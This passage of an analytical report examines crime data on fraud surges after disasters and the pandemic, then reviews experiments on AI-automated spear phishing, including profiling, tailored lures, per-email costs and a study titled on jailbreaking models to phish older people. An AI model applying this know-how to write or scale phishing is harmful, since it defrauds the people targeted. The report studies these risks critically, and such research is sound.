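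That count was 2.207 times as high in March as in February, and 1.706 times as high in April. The March count was also more than double January's, even though the organisation normally sees extra phishing in January because of holiday shopping. The number of phishing hostnames (the site names within web addresses) that people reported to the two clearinghouses did not increase significantly. Only 0.51% of the phishing websites in the organisation's data had pandemic content, and only 0.02% of the reported emails had a pandemic keyword in the subject or text.

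Pandemic-themed sites probably explain little of the rise in victims. Suppose 1,000 phishing sites drew one victim each in February, and the same number drew about 2,207 victims in March, when about five of them had a pandemic theme. If the other 995 still drew one victim each, the five themed sites would need to have drawn more than 240 each. Oest's team found that a small share of attacks can draw most of the victims, but it is still far more likely that ordinary fake sign-in pages drew more people than before.

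Bitaab and colleagues attribute the rise to more spam and to people spending more time online. The timing only partly fits the spam explanation. Users reported 1.06 times as many phishing emails in March as in February, and 2.64 times as many in April, but the number of victims doubled in March and was highest that month. Users may have reported late, or may have become more alert by April, when, according to Microsoft, many companies greatly expanded their phishing training. More time online or more clicks per message probably explains much of the March rise in victims, but the data are not enough to separate the two.

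The study also follows only one organisation, and the researchers warn that its industry may have kept the themed share low, since phishers don't need to mention a virus on a fake payment page. Phishers who had imitated airlines may also have switched to imitating financial firms when travel collapsed. Some of the rise in this organisation's victims would then be offset by a fall at other companies.

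Evidence from criminal forums weakly supports displacement. Bitaab and colleagues found 144 forum threads that mentioned the coronavirus. Over half were about compromised accounts, a third discussed the virus itself, and only one (0.7%) was about phishing. However, people who run large campaigns may not discuss them on open forums.

The two sets of findings are compatible because Microsoft counted attacks and Bitaab's team counted victims. The number of victims is the number of attempts times the share that reach someone times the share of those people who fall for it, so it can rise while the number of attempts stays level. Microsoft's April post reported that phishing was succeeding more often and that successful attacks were increasing in countries with outbreaks, though it gave no figures. Displacement therefore describes what most attackers did in early 2020 well, but it is a poor description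 of what happened to the people they targeted.

### Do people click more readily in a crisis?

Microsoft attributed the extra successes to stress, because anxious people click without looking. The idea is intuitive, but there is little evidence from actual disasters. Verma, Crane and Gnawali, in *Phishing During and After Disaster*, tried to collect some after Hurricane Harvey flooded Houston in August 2017. They emailed ten questions to all University of Houston students and employees, and 319 people answered in November and December.

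Most respondents, 63%, remembered no hurricane-related spam, and about 24% remembered receiving some after the storm. Of the 317 who answered the question, 20 (6.3%) said they had clicked a link or downloaded an attachment they normally would not have. Without a figure for an ordinary autumn, it is hard to say whether 6.3% is high.

Of the 99 people who had received hurricane spam during or after the storm, 10 (10.1%) had clicked on something unusual, compared with 10 of the 204 (4.9%) who had received none or only before the storm. The reported p-value, which is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the groups did not really differ, is below 0.044. By convention, researchers treat values under 0.05 as statistically significant.

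This result is fragile. Verma and colleagues used a one-tailed test, which counts only gaps in the expected direction. A two-tailed test, which counts gaps in both directions, would roughly double the p-value to just under 0.09. The result also depends on a few answers, because only 10 people in each group clicked. If two of the 10 in the hurricane-spam group had answered no, the one-tailed p-value would have been about 0.14.

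The answers also depend on what people remembered, and were willing to admit, two or three months later. People could not report a successful phishing attack they never noticed. The question covered any email, including a genuine message from an insurer, and the researchers did not ask which message each person had clicked on. They still describe the 10 people in the hurricane-spam group as having clicked on hurricane-related phishing.

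The storm itself may explain the gap. Nine of the 10 people who received hurricane spam and clicked said that Harvey had affected them at least a little, compared with four of the 10 in the other group. Someone with a flooded house has good reasons to open unfamiliar messages about insurance and aid, and may get more of them, both legitimate and fraudulent. Of the factors the researchers compared, a change in the amount of email best distinguished people who clicked from those who did not, though only by a small margin. People could click more because they receive more mail, even if their judgement has not changed.

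A controlled experiment could separate these explanations. During an emergency, an employer that already sends its staff harmless test phishing could randomly assign each person a crisis-themed or an ordinary message. Random assignment would make the groups similar in storm damage and mail volume, so a difference in click rates would reflect the theme. Sending the ordinary message again in a calm month would show whether people are more careless in general during emergencies. The Houston survey had neither random assignment nor a calm-period comparison, so it supports only a suspicion that survivors are easier to deceive.

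### Did the total rise in Britain?

Victims in the United Kingdom report fraud to one national centre, Action Fraud, so the country is a good place to study totals. For *Empty Streets, Busy Internet*, Kemp, Buil-Gil and colleagues (2021) obtained the centre's monthly counts from April 2017 to July 2020. They used ARIMA, a standard method that forecasts a series from its own past values, to estimate the range in which each month's count should fall 95% of the time.

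Reported cybercrime was above that range from March to May 2020, and total fraud was above it in May and June. Both were back within it by July. Online shopping fraud rose far above its forecast and was still above it in July, while ticket fraud, which normally rises in spring, fell almost to zero because there was little to buy tickets for. Door-to-door fraud continued its earlier decline. Total fraud and total cybercrime reported by organisations stayed within the expected range, so the rise came from reports by individuals.

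Because the numbers soon fell back, Kemp and colleagues suspect that existing offenders became busier and that few new ones joined them. They had no data on offenders to check this.

*The Effect of COVID-19 Restrictions on Routine Activities and Online Crime* (Johnson and Nikolovska, 2022) extended the series to August 2021, covering three national lockdowns. If being at home exposes people to online fraud, such fraud should rise with each lockdown and fall after it, and doorstep fraud should do the opposite. The researchers compared monthly reports with Google's movement data and official figures on internet sales, adjusting for seasons and long-term trends. In months when people moved about less, there was more online shopping fraud, more hacking of personal accounts and less doorstep fraud. Higher internet sales were also associated with more online shopping fraud, but had no clear link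 with hacking.

The doorstep result makes the other findings more credible, because reports of doorstep fraud should have risen too if people had merely become more willing to report crime. The pattern also suggests that the crisis theme was not the cause, since someone shopping online during a lockdown can fall for a fake games console as easily as for a fake mask.

The rise may have lasted longer than Kemp's short series suggested. *Offline crime bounces back to pre-COVID levels, cyber stays high*, a study of police data from Northern Ireland up to May 2021, found that offline crime had returned to normal but online crime had not.

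All these series depend on victims reporting fraud. The Crime Survey for England and Wales avoids that problem by asking a sample of residents about their experiences, reported or not. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) used it to estimate that there were 4.5 million frauds in the year to March 2022, 25% more than in the year to March 2020. Action Fraud's count had risen by 28%, from 312,035 to 398,022, in the year to March 2021, according to Police Professional's *'Substantial' rise in fraud and hacking during coronavirus pandemic*. The periods differ, and the survey had moved from face-to-face to telephone interviews, though the ONS adjusted its comparison for this. Still, the similar increases from two such different methods suggest that most of the rise was real.

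By contrast, a survey by Hawdon and colleagues, described by Johnson and Nikolovska, found no difference in the share of people victimised online before the pandemic and at its start. But the people in the pandemic sample were asked about the twelve months up to April 2020, nearly all of which came before the lockdowns, so the survey could hardly have detected a rise.

The Independent reported that total fraud in the crime survey was back at its pre-pandemic level in the year to March 2023, but its make-up had changed. Bank and credit account fraud had fallen by 14%. Advance fee fraud, in which the victim pays up front for a benefit that never arrives, had grown from 60,000 offences to 391,000. This looks like displacement between types of fraud, over three years rather than a few weeks. Many other things changed in those years, so the pandemic may be only part of the cause.

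### What American complaint figures include

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 791,790 complaints in 2020, up 69% from 467,361 in 2019. About 28,500 of the 2020 complaints concerned COVID-19, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tabulating COVID-19-Related Fraud and Financial Loss* (2021). Even if the pandemic caused all of them, they make up less than 9% of the increase. Many also did not involve lures. One major category was the theft of relief money, such as unemployment benefits and small-business loans, which is taken directly from government programmes.

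Phishing complaints to the same centre more than doubled in 2020, from 114,702 to 241,342, according to CPS-VO's *Internet Crime Complaints Surge in 2020, Fueled By Pandemic*. Bitaab's team saw similar growth in victims at one company in March, but the centre's figure covers a whole year and depends on who chose to complain.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) recorded fraud losses of $3.3 billion in 2020, up from $1.8 billion in 2019. Some of the increase may come from changes in how it collected reports. In 2020 it opened a new reporting website and began to receive data from the FBI centre and two state agencies, so the FTC and FBI figures are no longer independent of each other.

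The FTC separately counted fraud reports that mentioned the pandemic. The Congressional Research Service lists 226,023 of them between January 2020 and late March 2021, with losses of $386.8 million. Those losses equal about a quarter of the $1.5 billion rise in yearly losses, although they cover nearly three more months. The biggest categories were online shopping and travel, and the travel reports included disputes over refunds and cancelled trips. The count could therefore include a complaint about a real airline, but it would miss a loss to a fake relief fund if the victim never mentioned the virus. By mid-October 2021, NBC DFW reported, the losses had reached $586 million, but daily reports had fallen to their lowest level since mid-March 2020.

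For storms and floods, the natural source would be the National Center for Disaster Fraud, which the Justice Department set up after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Insurance Journal (2016) reported that the center had logged more than 1,200 complaints about Louisiana's August 2016 floods by early October. These typically involved residents who had obtained federal aid by fraud, dishonest contractors and other scams aimed at survivors, so the total combines fraud against the relief effort with fraud against survivors. After Hurricanes Harvey and Irma, the center had about 400 complaints by mid-September 2017, according to The Washington Times (2017). That lower count came within weeks of the storms, when many survivors had more urgent things to do than file complaints.

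The center's running total is even harder to use. It was more than 68,000 in October 2016 and, according to the Justice Department, over 92,000 in January 2019. During the pandemic the department told the public to send COVID-19 complaints there too, so later growth partly reflects that instruction. The department closed the center on 31 March 2026. *Closing the National Center for Disaster Fraud* (2026) says the center had processed more than a million complaints, but the archived page *About The National Center for Disaster Fraud* (2026) gives over 220,000 received since 2005. The two figures may count different things, and the department does not explain the gap. It now sends victims to different agencies depending on the type of fraud, so the next disaster will have no comparable national tally.

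Classification matters just as much in the FBI's data on false charities. The FBI's *Beware of Charitable Fraud Related to Mass Casualty and Disaster Events* (2025) reports more than 4,500 complaints and about $96 million in losses in 2024 from fraudulent charities, crowdfunding accounts and disaster relief campaigns. The FBI's complaint center, IC3 (2026), lists only 662 charity complaints in its table of crime types for 2025, against 191,561 for phishing and spoofing. The 2024 figure probably covers a wider group, including complaints that the center files under other crime types, because a real fall of 85% in a year is unlikely, especially as 2025 began with the Los Angeles fires.

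### Themed scams, total fraud and losses

Themed scams rise quickly after an emergency, but they are a small part of all fraud where both have been counted. Pandemic complaints were 3.6% of all complaints to the FBI's center in 2020, and the 4,500 complaints about charities and disaster relief were roughly 0.5% in 2024. These national shares hide how unevenly the scams fall. Most of the survivors in the Census Bureau's survey had encountered a possible scam, and a wave of emails from fake relief agencies can dominate inboxes in one flooded county without noticeably changing the national total.

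Total fraud rose in the pandemic, and the British evidence ties most of the rise to changes in daily life. That result may not apply to other emergencies, since an earthquake does not move a whole country's work and shopping online. Crisis scams may mostly replace other fraud in those cases, but the disaster complaint figures can't settle the question. Fraud is also rising from year to year. The FBI's center received over a million complaints in 2025, up from 859,532 in 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. The ONS, in its bulletin for the year to June 2026, names fraud as an exception to a decade of generally falling crime. Comparing the month after a disaster with the same month a year earlier will therefore probably show an increase that has nothing to do with the disaster.

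Reported losses can change even when the number of scams does not. According to the FTC, American consumers reported losing $12.5 billion in 2024, 25% more than in 2023, while the number of fraud reports stayed stable. Losses rose because 38% of people who reported a fraud had lost money, up from 27%. For 2025 the FTC put losses at about $16 billion, another rise of about 25%. An FTC official quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* attributed part of that rise to a sharp increase in losses of $100,000 or more, and said that reported losses are only a fraction of the real ones. An FTC estimate that adjusts for under-reporting is $195.9 billion, according to the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform's *As Trump Administration Dismantles CFPB, Consumers Face Rising Scams*.

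Crisis-themed scams mostly take relatively small sums. The median loss in the FTC's pandemic reports was $392. False charities and relief campaigns took $96 million in 2024, about 0.6% of the $16 billion in online fraud losses that the FBI counted that year, so doubling that amount would have raised the FBI's total by less than 1%. Investment scams alone cost consumers $5.7 billion in the FTC's 2024 data.

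## What does AI change in phishing?

Language models have made it easy to write a separate, fluent message to each target and to keep talking to anyone who answers. In a field experiment on 7,741 university employees, tailored AI emails drew more clicks than mass mailings but fewer than emails a human researcher wrote one at a time. A phisher also has to choose targets, often translate the lure, build the page behind the link, answer replies and move the money. There is less evidence on how AI affects those tasks, and much of it comes from experiments rather than crimes.

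### Choosing targets

Most phishers send one message to every address they have. In spear phishing, the attacker tailors the message to a single person, which used to require research by hand. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) automated that research in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. Their tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o to search the web for information about each volunteer and write a profile. It gathered accurate and useful information in 88% of cases, found the right person but little else in 8%, and profiled the wrong person in 4%. The volunteers had told the researchers where they studied or worked and in what field, which made the task easier than it would be for a criminal.

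In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) worked with TU Braunschweig, a German university. Starting with only email addresses, they found public information linked to 4,010 of its 7,741 employees (51.8%). The share would probably be lower among groups such as homeowners in a flooded county, because universities list their staff online.

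### Writing the lure

In early experiments, people wrote more effective phishing emails than AI did. *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024) tested emails on 112 volunteers in four groups. Generic phishing drew clicks from 19% to 28% of recipients, and emails written by GPT drew 30% to 44%. Emails that people wrote using the V-Triad, a set of rules for making a message look credible and relevant to its reader, drew 69% to 79%. The gap was much smaller in an IBM test at a healthcare company, where human-written emails had a 3% better click rate than ChatGPT's, according to TechRepublic. Two other organisations withdrew from that test because their security chiefs feared the emails would fool too many employees.

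Heiding's team then found no gap between AI and human experts. They recruited 101 people around universities, offered a $5 gift card, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly assigned them to four groups of about 25. In the control group, which received a generic phishing email, 12% clicked the link. The click rate was 54% for emails by human experts and also 54% for emails that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, wrote from the automated profiles. It was 56% for AI emails that a person could correct before sending. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), has the same figures.

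With groups this small, a measured 54% is consistent with a true rate from about 35% to 72%, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between the AI and the experts. The experts also wrote one email, an invitation to join research projects, and sent it to their whole group, while the AI wrote a separate email to each person. The result therefore shows that individually tailored AI emails matched a single well-chosen human template. The 12% baseline is also only a rough guide to ordinary spam, because mail programs kept blocking the control email, which came from real spam, until the researchers toned it down.

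Czybik's team compared AI and human phishing emails as part of a university's compulsory phishing training. The staff knew that fake phishing emails might arrive in the following weeks. Of the people with public information, 3,310 received an AI email tailored to them. A senior researcher wrote individual emails by hand to another 100, with five minutes to read up on each person and two minutes to write. Everyone else received one of two generic emails, one written by a person and one by GPT-4o. The researcher's individual emails drew clicks from 24.2% of recipients, the tailored AI emails from 10.0%, the generic human email from 4.1% and the generic AI email from 3.7%.

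Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation almost triples the click rate, but their groups differed in more than the email. Everyone who received a tailored email had a web presence, while most of those who received a generic one did not. As a check, the team also sent generic emails to 600 people with public information, and their click rates ranged from 3.3% to 7.6%. Compared with those rates, tailoring by AI probably came closer to doubling clicks. The result for human-written emails rests on only 24 clicks from 99 delivered emails, which fits a true rate of about 17% to 34%, but even the low end of that range is higher than the click rate for the AI emails.

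This experiment also used weaker AI than was available. Czybik's team ran small open models on their own hardware, as a criminal might to avoid a company's scrutiny. In a small trial, ChatGPT produced better profiles than those models. Newer models are better than the ones in both experiments, so an attacker today could probably get higher click rates with AI than either experiment found.

More information about a target did not always make the emails more effective. The third of recipients with the longest profiles clicked on 6.3% of the tailored emails, compared with 12.7% and 12.1% in the other two groups. When the models had a lot of material, they paraphrased more and kept fewer concrete details. People with a large public presence may also be warier.

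Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) examined the same question by survey in *Engineered Persuasion*. They told 180 working Americans to expect simulated phishing, and GPT-4o wrote eight emails for each person. The emails used four levels of detail, starting with the person's workplace and adding, in turn, their name and job title, their duties, and a colleague and shared project. Each further level raised the email's convincingness by 2.4 points out of 100. It also raised the odds that a person would say they would open the link (the number who would divided by the number who would not) by 28%.

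The odds of clicking roughly double over the three steps from the least detailed email to the most detailed. If 20% of people would click on the plainest email, about 34% would click on the most detailed one. Participants knew the emails were fake and only said what they would do, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. Wrong or out-of-place details made people suspicious. People who would not click were less likely to report a more detailed email and more likely to delete it. Fewer reports would slow the blocklists that depend on them.

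In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), one group of participants rated real phishing emails from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, and another rated AI-written emails that drew on public social media data. The AI emails scored 4.17 for realism, compared with 3.77 for the real ones. Emails that seemed more personal also seemed less suspicious. The experiment measured ratings rather than clicks, but its results are consistent with the survey's.

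### Messages about a current event

*Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) describes a study in which a university's security team sent fake phishing emails to 9,129 employees. GPT-4 wrote half of the emails, and a communications professional wrote the other half from the same instructions. One pair of emails seemed to come from the recipient's supervisor, another offered a job, and the third used a topic in the news, asking people to reserve glasses for an approaching solar eclipse. The university was planning eclipse events, and phishers had exploited timely events there before.

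Overall, 12.15% of recipients clicked on the AI emails and 10.92% on the human ones, a gap that chance alone would produce about one time in fifteen. The eclipse email was the exception, with 10.34% clicking on GPT-4's version and 6.66% on the human version. The shares who entered data were 4.19% and 2.51%. Both differences were statistically significant. However, each of these rates comes from a single text, so GPT-4 may have done better than one particular email rather than human writers in general.

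The topic of the email mattered more than who wrote it. The supervisor's request drew over 21% and the job offer under 5%, whoever the author was. An email about an event that everyone was expecting worked better than the job offer, but less than half as well as the supervisor's request. All the emails appeared to come from inside the university, and people who entered data said this had strongly influenced them. A stranger collecting for earthquake victims would not have that advantage.

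Click rates also depend on who receives the email. Czybik and colleagues cite an experiment by Weinz and others with 36,699 participants, in which AI emails drew click rates above 30%, particularly in smaller companies. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Heiding and Lermen sent 268 AI emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 people (11%) clicked. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them careful. The study had no control group, so it cannot show whether AI made any difference.

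| Experiment | Recipients | AI emails | Human emails | Generic or control emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* | 112 volunteers | 30–44% | 69–79% | 19–28% |
| *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* | 9,129 university employees | 12.15% | 10.92% | None |
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 volunteers around universities | 54%, tailored to each person | 54%, one email for the whole group | 12% |
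| Heiding and Lermen | 108 older volunteers | 11% of people, over one to three emails | None | None |
| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 university employees | 10.0%, tailored to each person | 24.2%, tailored to each person | 3.7% (AI), 4.1% (human) |

### What cheap writing is worth

Click rates differ widely between these experiments, but AI saves a lot of labour in all of the cost estimates. Heiding's team needed about 34 minutes to research and write one personalised email by hand, and their tool did it for about four cents. In the Braunschweig experiment, the human researcher took seven minutes per email, while the AI took about 45 seconds on one graphics processor and cost under three cents.

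Suppose a gang wants to write individually to 10,000 households after a flood. At seven minutes per email, one person would need about 1,170 hours, or 29 working weeks, which is too slow because disasters leave the headlines within weeks. The AI could finish while the flood was still in the news, taking 125 hours on one processor or half a day on ten, at a cost of about $300. If the Braunschweig click rates carried over, the AI emails would bring in 1,000 clicks and the generic human-written one 410.

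The gain from AI may be smaller in a real disaster, because it already gives thousands of people something in common. One email about flood insurance fits a whole county, much as one invitation to a research project fitted all the students in the expert group of Heiding's experiment. A phisher could get much of the benefit of personalisation from the news alone. None of these experiments used a disaster, so we can only guess how much AI would add.

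### Translating and building pages

Czybik's team used GPT-4o to write their generic email in both English and the local language, and it drew about as many clicks as the human-written one. Heiding and Lermen argue that language models remove the language barrier that used to hold back international fraud. They tested only English emails, and the click-rate experiments above did not compare AI translations with native speakers' writing, but the argument is plausible because current models translate fluently between major languages. The effect would be visible in an emergency abroad, for instance if English-speaking fraudsters began writing to Venezuelan families in good Spanish.

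Many phishers build the page behind the link with a kit, a ready-made package containing a copied website and a way to collect passwords. Heiding and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which researchers explored whether ChatGPT could produce complete kits. Evidence from real attacks is more limited. The email security company Sublime Security describes a campaign against American organisations that Microsoft detected on 18 August 2025. The attackers wanted passwords and used a language model to scramble material so that security tools would struggle to read it. One campaign shows that criminals do this, but not that it is common. Kits were cheap long before language models, so AI probably saves a phisher less work on kits than on writing to people one by one.

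### Answering replies

A fake relief page can take a payment without any conversation, but romance and investment scams, and many personal appeals for money, depend on days or weeks of messages. This limits how many victims one person can handle. Criminals already use language models for this work. Reuters journalists, who collaborated with Heiding and Lermen, documented people whom gangs had abducted and forced to use the models on targets while working in scam factories in Southeast Asia. In those cases, AI assisted human workers rather than replacing them.

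The best evidence on how persuasive an AI conversation can be comes from legal fundraising. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Before deciding, 1,528 people chatted by text with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, and 1,019 chatted with one of 18 professional canvassers. Another 341 had a conversation unrelated to politics or giving. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023, and the canvassers earned £140 an hour during the experiment.

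Compared with the unrelated conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The share of people who gave was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, but the bigger difference was in the amount. Donors who had talked to the AI gave about 13 pence more on average than donors who had talked to a canvasser.

In related experiments on political opinions, the AI's advantage came from how much information it could deliver. Champion debaters wrote 54-word replies in about 95 seconds each, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. The share of a partner's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt the partner had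 lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

That matters for charity fraud, because a scammer can use the same conversation as a real charity and change only where the money goes. But the donors in the experiment were paid volunteers who chatted for about ten minutes and gave away money they had just received. A stranger who texts people after a hurricane would lose most of them at the first message. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. This fading limits a charity's gains more than a thief's, because the thief needs only one payment.

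In *From Trust to Compromise*, Tewari, Arachchilage and colleagues built a simulator in which an AI attacker gradually builds rapport with a simulated victim, who then does something outside the chat. The simulator can help test defences, but simulated victims cannot show how often real people would give in.

### Moving the money

A thief also needs an account to receive the victim's payment, and someone to collect the money before a bank freezes it. The experiments above stop at a click, a stated intention or a small donation, so they do not measure this step. According to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), the FBI lists fake identification documents among the things scammers make with AI. These could help someone open an account under a false name.

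Banks can still stop a fraud after the lure has worked. An 85-year-old retired physician who volunteered for Heiding and Lermen's study and clicked on an AI email told them he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the transaction. If AI makes the earlier steps much faster, accounts and payments will probably become the bottleneck for some gangs.

### How much malicious email does AI write?

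Experiments show what AI can do, but measuring how much criminals use it requires samples of real mail. *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) examines hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that the security company Barracuda detected. It estimates that by April 2025 AI had generated at least 51% of the spam and about 14% of the business email compromise messages, in which a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier to obtain a payment.

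Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) describes how researchers measured their detectors' mistakes, given that nobody can know for certain who wrote a particular email. They measured each detector's false positive rate on emails sent before ChatGPT became public in November 2022. People almost certainly wrote those emails, so the researchers counted any that a detector flagged as false positives. All three detectors showed a steady rise in apparent AI use after ChatGPT's release, and the researchers took their estimates from the most precise one.

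The false positive rate leads to an estimate of the true share. Detectors flag some AI emails correctly and some human emails by mistake, so:

share flagged = recall × AI share + false positive rate × (1 − AI share)

Solving for the AI share gives:

AI share = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

In an invented example, a detector wrongly flags 1% of old emails and flags 51.5% of new ones. If it catches every AI email, AI wrote 51% of the new emails. If it catches only 80% of them, the share is 64%. Assuming that the detector catches every AI email therefore gives a minimum for the AI share.

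One weakness of the date method is that people's writing may have changed since 2022. Someone who reads a lot of chatbot prose may start to write like a chatbot, and a detector would then flag a larger share of human emails than it did in the old sample. If the false positive rate in the example had risen from 1% to 5%, the estimate of 51% would fall only to about 49%, but an estimate of 14%, made in the same way, would fall to about 10%. The finding that AI wrote about half of spam is therefore more reliable than the figure for business email compromise. Both figures cover only emails that Barracuda caught. If AI helps emails get past the filters, the real shares are higher.

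The estimates also count any email whose text came from a model, including old scams that someone has only reworded. Columbia Engineering quotes Hao, the lead researcher, as saying that attackers mainly use AI to fix typos and grammar, not to change their strategies. The team also found several versions of the same message, which could help an attacker get past filters that look for known text. Rewriting existing scam emails with AI raises the AI share without adding to fraud, just as switching them to an earthquake theme raises the number of earthquake scams without adding to fraud.

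AI companies also have evidence of misuse, because some criminals use their services. Heiding and Lermen cite a 2025 report in which OpenAI said it had disrupted more than forty malicious networks that used its models, and Anthropic described similar work. These reports show that misuse happens but not how common it is, because the companies count only the users they catch and cannot see anyone who runs an open model on their own computer.

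### What the FBI's $893 million counts

In its report on 2025, the FBI's complaint center listed AI-related complaints separately for the first time. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* reports 22,364 such complaints, with $893 million in losses. PPC Land gives the totals from the same FBI report as 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in losses. AI-related complaints thus accounted for 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all losses.

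The FBI's AI count includes complaints that mention artificial intelligence, so it depends on what victims noticed and chose to mention. Someone who paid after reading a fluent AI-written email probably doesn't know that a model wrote it, so the count misses the case. Someone who put money into a fake fund that promised profits from AI trading might mention AI and be counted, even if people wrote the whole pitch. The FBI has said that the count may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

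Investment scams make the problem of false inclusions more serious because they account for $632 million of the $893 million, or about 71%. iTnews describes that money as confirmed AI-assisted fraud, but a reference to AI in a complaint does not confirm that AI was used. Even if all of it involved AI, $632 million is only about 7% of the $8.6 billion that IC3 reports for investment scams in 2025.

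The average loss in an AI-related complaint was about $40,000, nearly twice the average of about $20,700 for all complaints. The large share of investment scams, which take big sums, could explain the difference even if AI made no scam more costly. AI-related fraud other than investment scams comes to about $261 million, and fake charities and aid agencies can account for only part of that. The total also doesn't show how much AI added to losses, because some victims would have lost the same money to a human writer.

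### AI in actual emergencies

Cases from real emergencies are harder to classify, because a false image may or may not be part of a fraud. After the earthquakes in Turkey and Syria in February 2023, BBC News described Twitter accounts that asked for cryptocurrency donations. One used an AI-generated picture of a firefighter holding a rescued child, in which the firefighter had six fingers on one hand. According to a Greek newspaper, an officer in Greece's fire service had made the picture, so the fraudsters had probably taken it from the internet.

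That case counts as a scam because the appeal included a payment address and the BBC traced a wallet to scam posts from 2018, which suggests that an existing operation was using a new story. AI supplied one emotional picture, but a news photograph could have illustrated the appeal just as well.

After Hurricane Helene in 2024, an AI-generated picture of a crying girl in a boat with a puppy spread widely on social media. Many people shared it to criticise the government's response to the storm. That is misinformation, and it becomes fraud only if someone uses the picture to ask for money under false pretences. A count of false disaster images would include both and so overstate the number of scams.

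KTVU reports that the FBI lists voice clones and fake videos of public figures or relatives among scammers' methods, but the list covers all kinds of fraud. Barracuda's sample likewise covers spam on every subject, so its 51% figure doesn't measure how much disaster spam AI wrote. To confirm that fraudsters used AI in a particular emergency, an investigator would need the fake material and evidence of where the money was meant to go.

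## Do past surges predict the next AI-assisted one?

Past surges predict fairly well when crisis-themed domains will appear after the next disaster, and roughly how many. They are a poor guide to how many people will lose money, because researchers have rarely counted the victims. AI will also probably change messages and conversations more than domain names, which make up most of the historical data.

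### Forecasting from similar cases

Reference-class forecasting starts from how similar cases turned out, then adjusts for what is different about the new one. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*. In 2019, a forecasting tournament asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile that summer. One forecaster reasoned about how the country's leader behaves when he feels ignored, which psychologists call the inside view because it relies on the details of the case. Another took the outside view and noted that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017.

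Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky outlined the method in 1979 as a remedy for planners' optimism. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes its first use in project management, for a tram line in Edinburgh. The planner collects past projects of the same type and checks how far they ran over budget. Based on past rail projects, a rail budget needs to grow by 40% to have an even chance of being enough, and by 68% to cut the risk of an overrun to 10%.

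Those rail figures come from *Reference class forecasting*, a review of 61 articles on the method by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues. Most of the articles found that it improved cost estimates, but a long study of a Danish public project found no improvement. A study of a construction project found that the method outperformed others only when the past cases closely resembled the new one. The review also cites a 2017 finding that nobody had statistically validated the method outside engineering.

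Forecasting tournaments in other fields offer some evidence on whether comparison with past cases improves predictions. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned forecasters to a training session of under an hour or to no training. Over four years of geopolitical questions, the trained forecasters were 6% to 11% more accurate. The training also covered several other techniques, so the experiment can't show how much comparison with past cases contributed. Karvetski's team found that the best forecasters referred to comparable cases more often, but those forecasters may differ from others in many other ways.

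Choosing the reference class is the hard part. A narrow class, such as earthquakes above magnitude 7 in Latin America, contains few events, while a broad one, such as all emergencies, mixes a pandemic with a flood in one county. Conversable Economist's *Reference class forecasting* (2023) quotes Kahneman's advice, which he thought Flyvbjerg would also give, to try several classes and think harder if they disagree.

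### Six quantities to forecast

A "surge" combines several things that AI could affect differently, so each needs its own forecast.

Themed scams follow nearly every large, well-publicised emergency, so AI can hardly make them more likely. On 10 August 2026 a magnitude 7.4 earthquake struck Colombia and killed at least 273 people, according to the Pan American Health Organization's bulletin *Natural Hazards Monitoring* (2026). Within three days the police were warning of false donation appeals and phone calls, as Campo (2026) reports in *Alerta por estafas tras el terremoto en Colombia*. Nobody has published how often scams follow small disasters that get little coverage, and AI could make them more common there. Past surges are therefore a firm basis for predicting scams after the next large disaster, but predictions for small ones are speculative.

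Buyers registered the first crisis-themed domains within hours of the Los Angeles fires starting and less than a day after the Venezuelan earthquake. Some registered war-themed domains in December, before the capture of Maduro. Buying a domain already takes only minutes, so AI is unlikely to shorten this delay much. It could shorten the next step, setting up a convincing page in the victims' language, but nobody has measured how long that step takes.

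Domain registrations peaked one day after the Venezuelan earthquake and tapered off within three more days. Registrations about the pandemic and the war in Ukraine took weeks to peak or decline. AI doesn't change when the public pays attention, so the timing of the peak will probably stay the same. Two plausible guesses are that the peak could be higher if sites become cheaper to build, and that the surge could last longer if software can keep talking to victims after news coverage fades.

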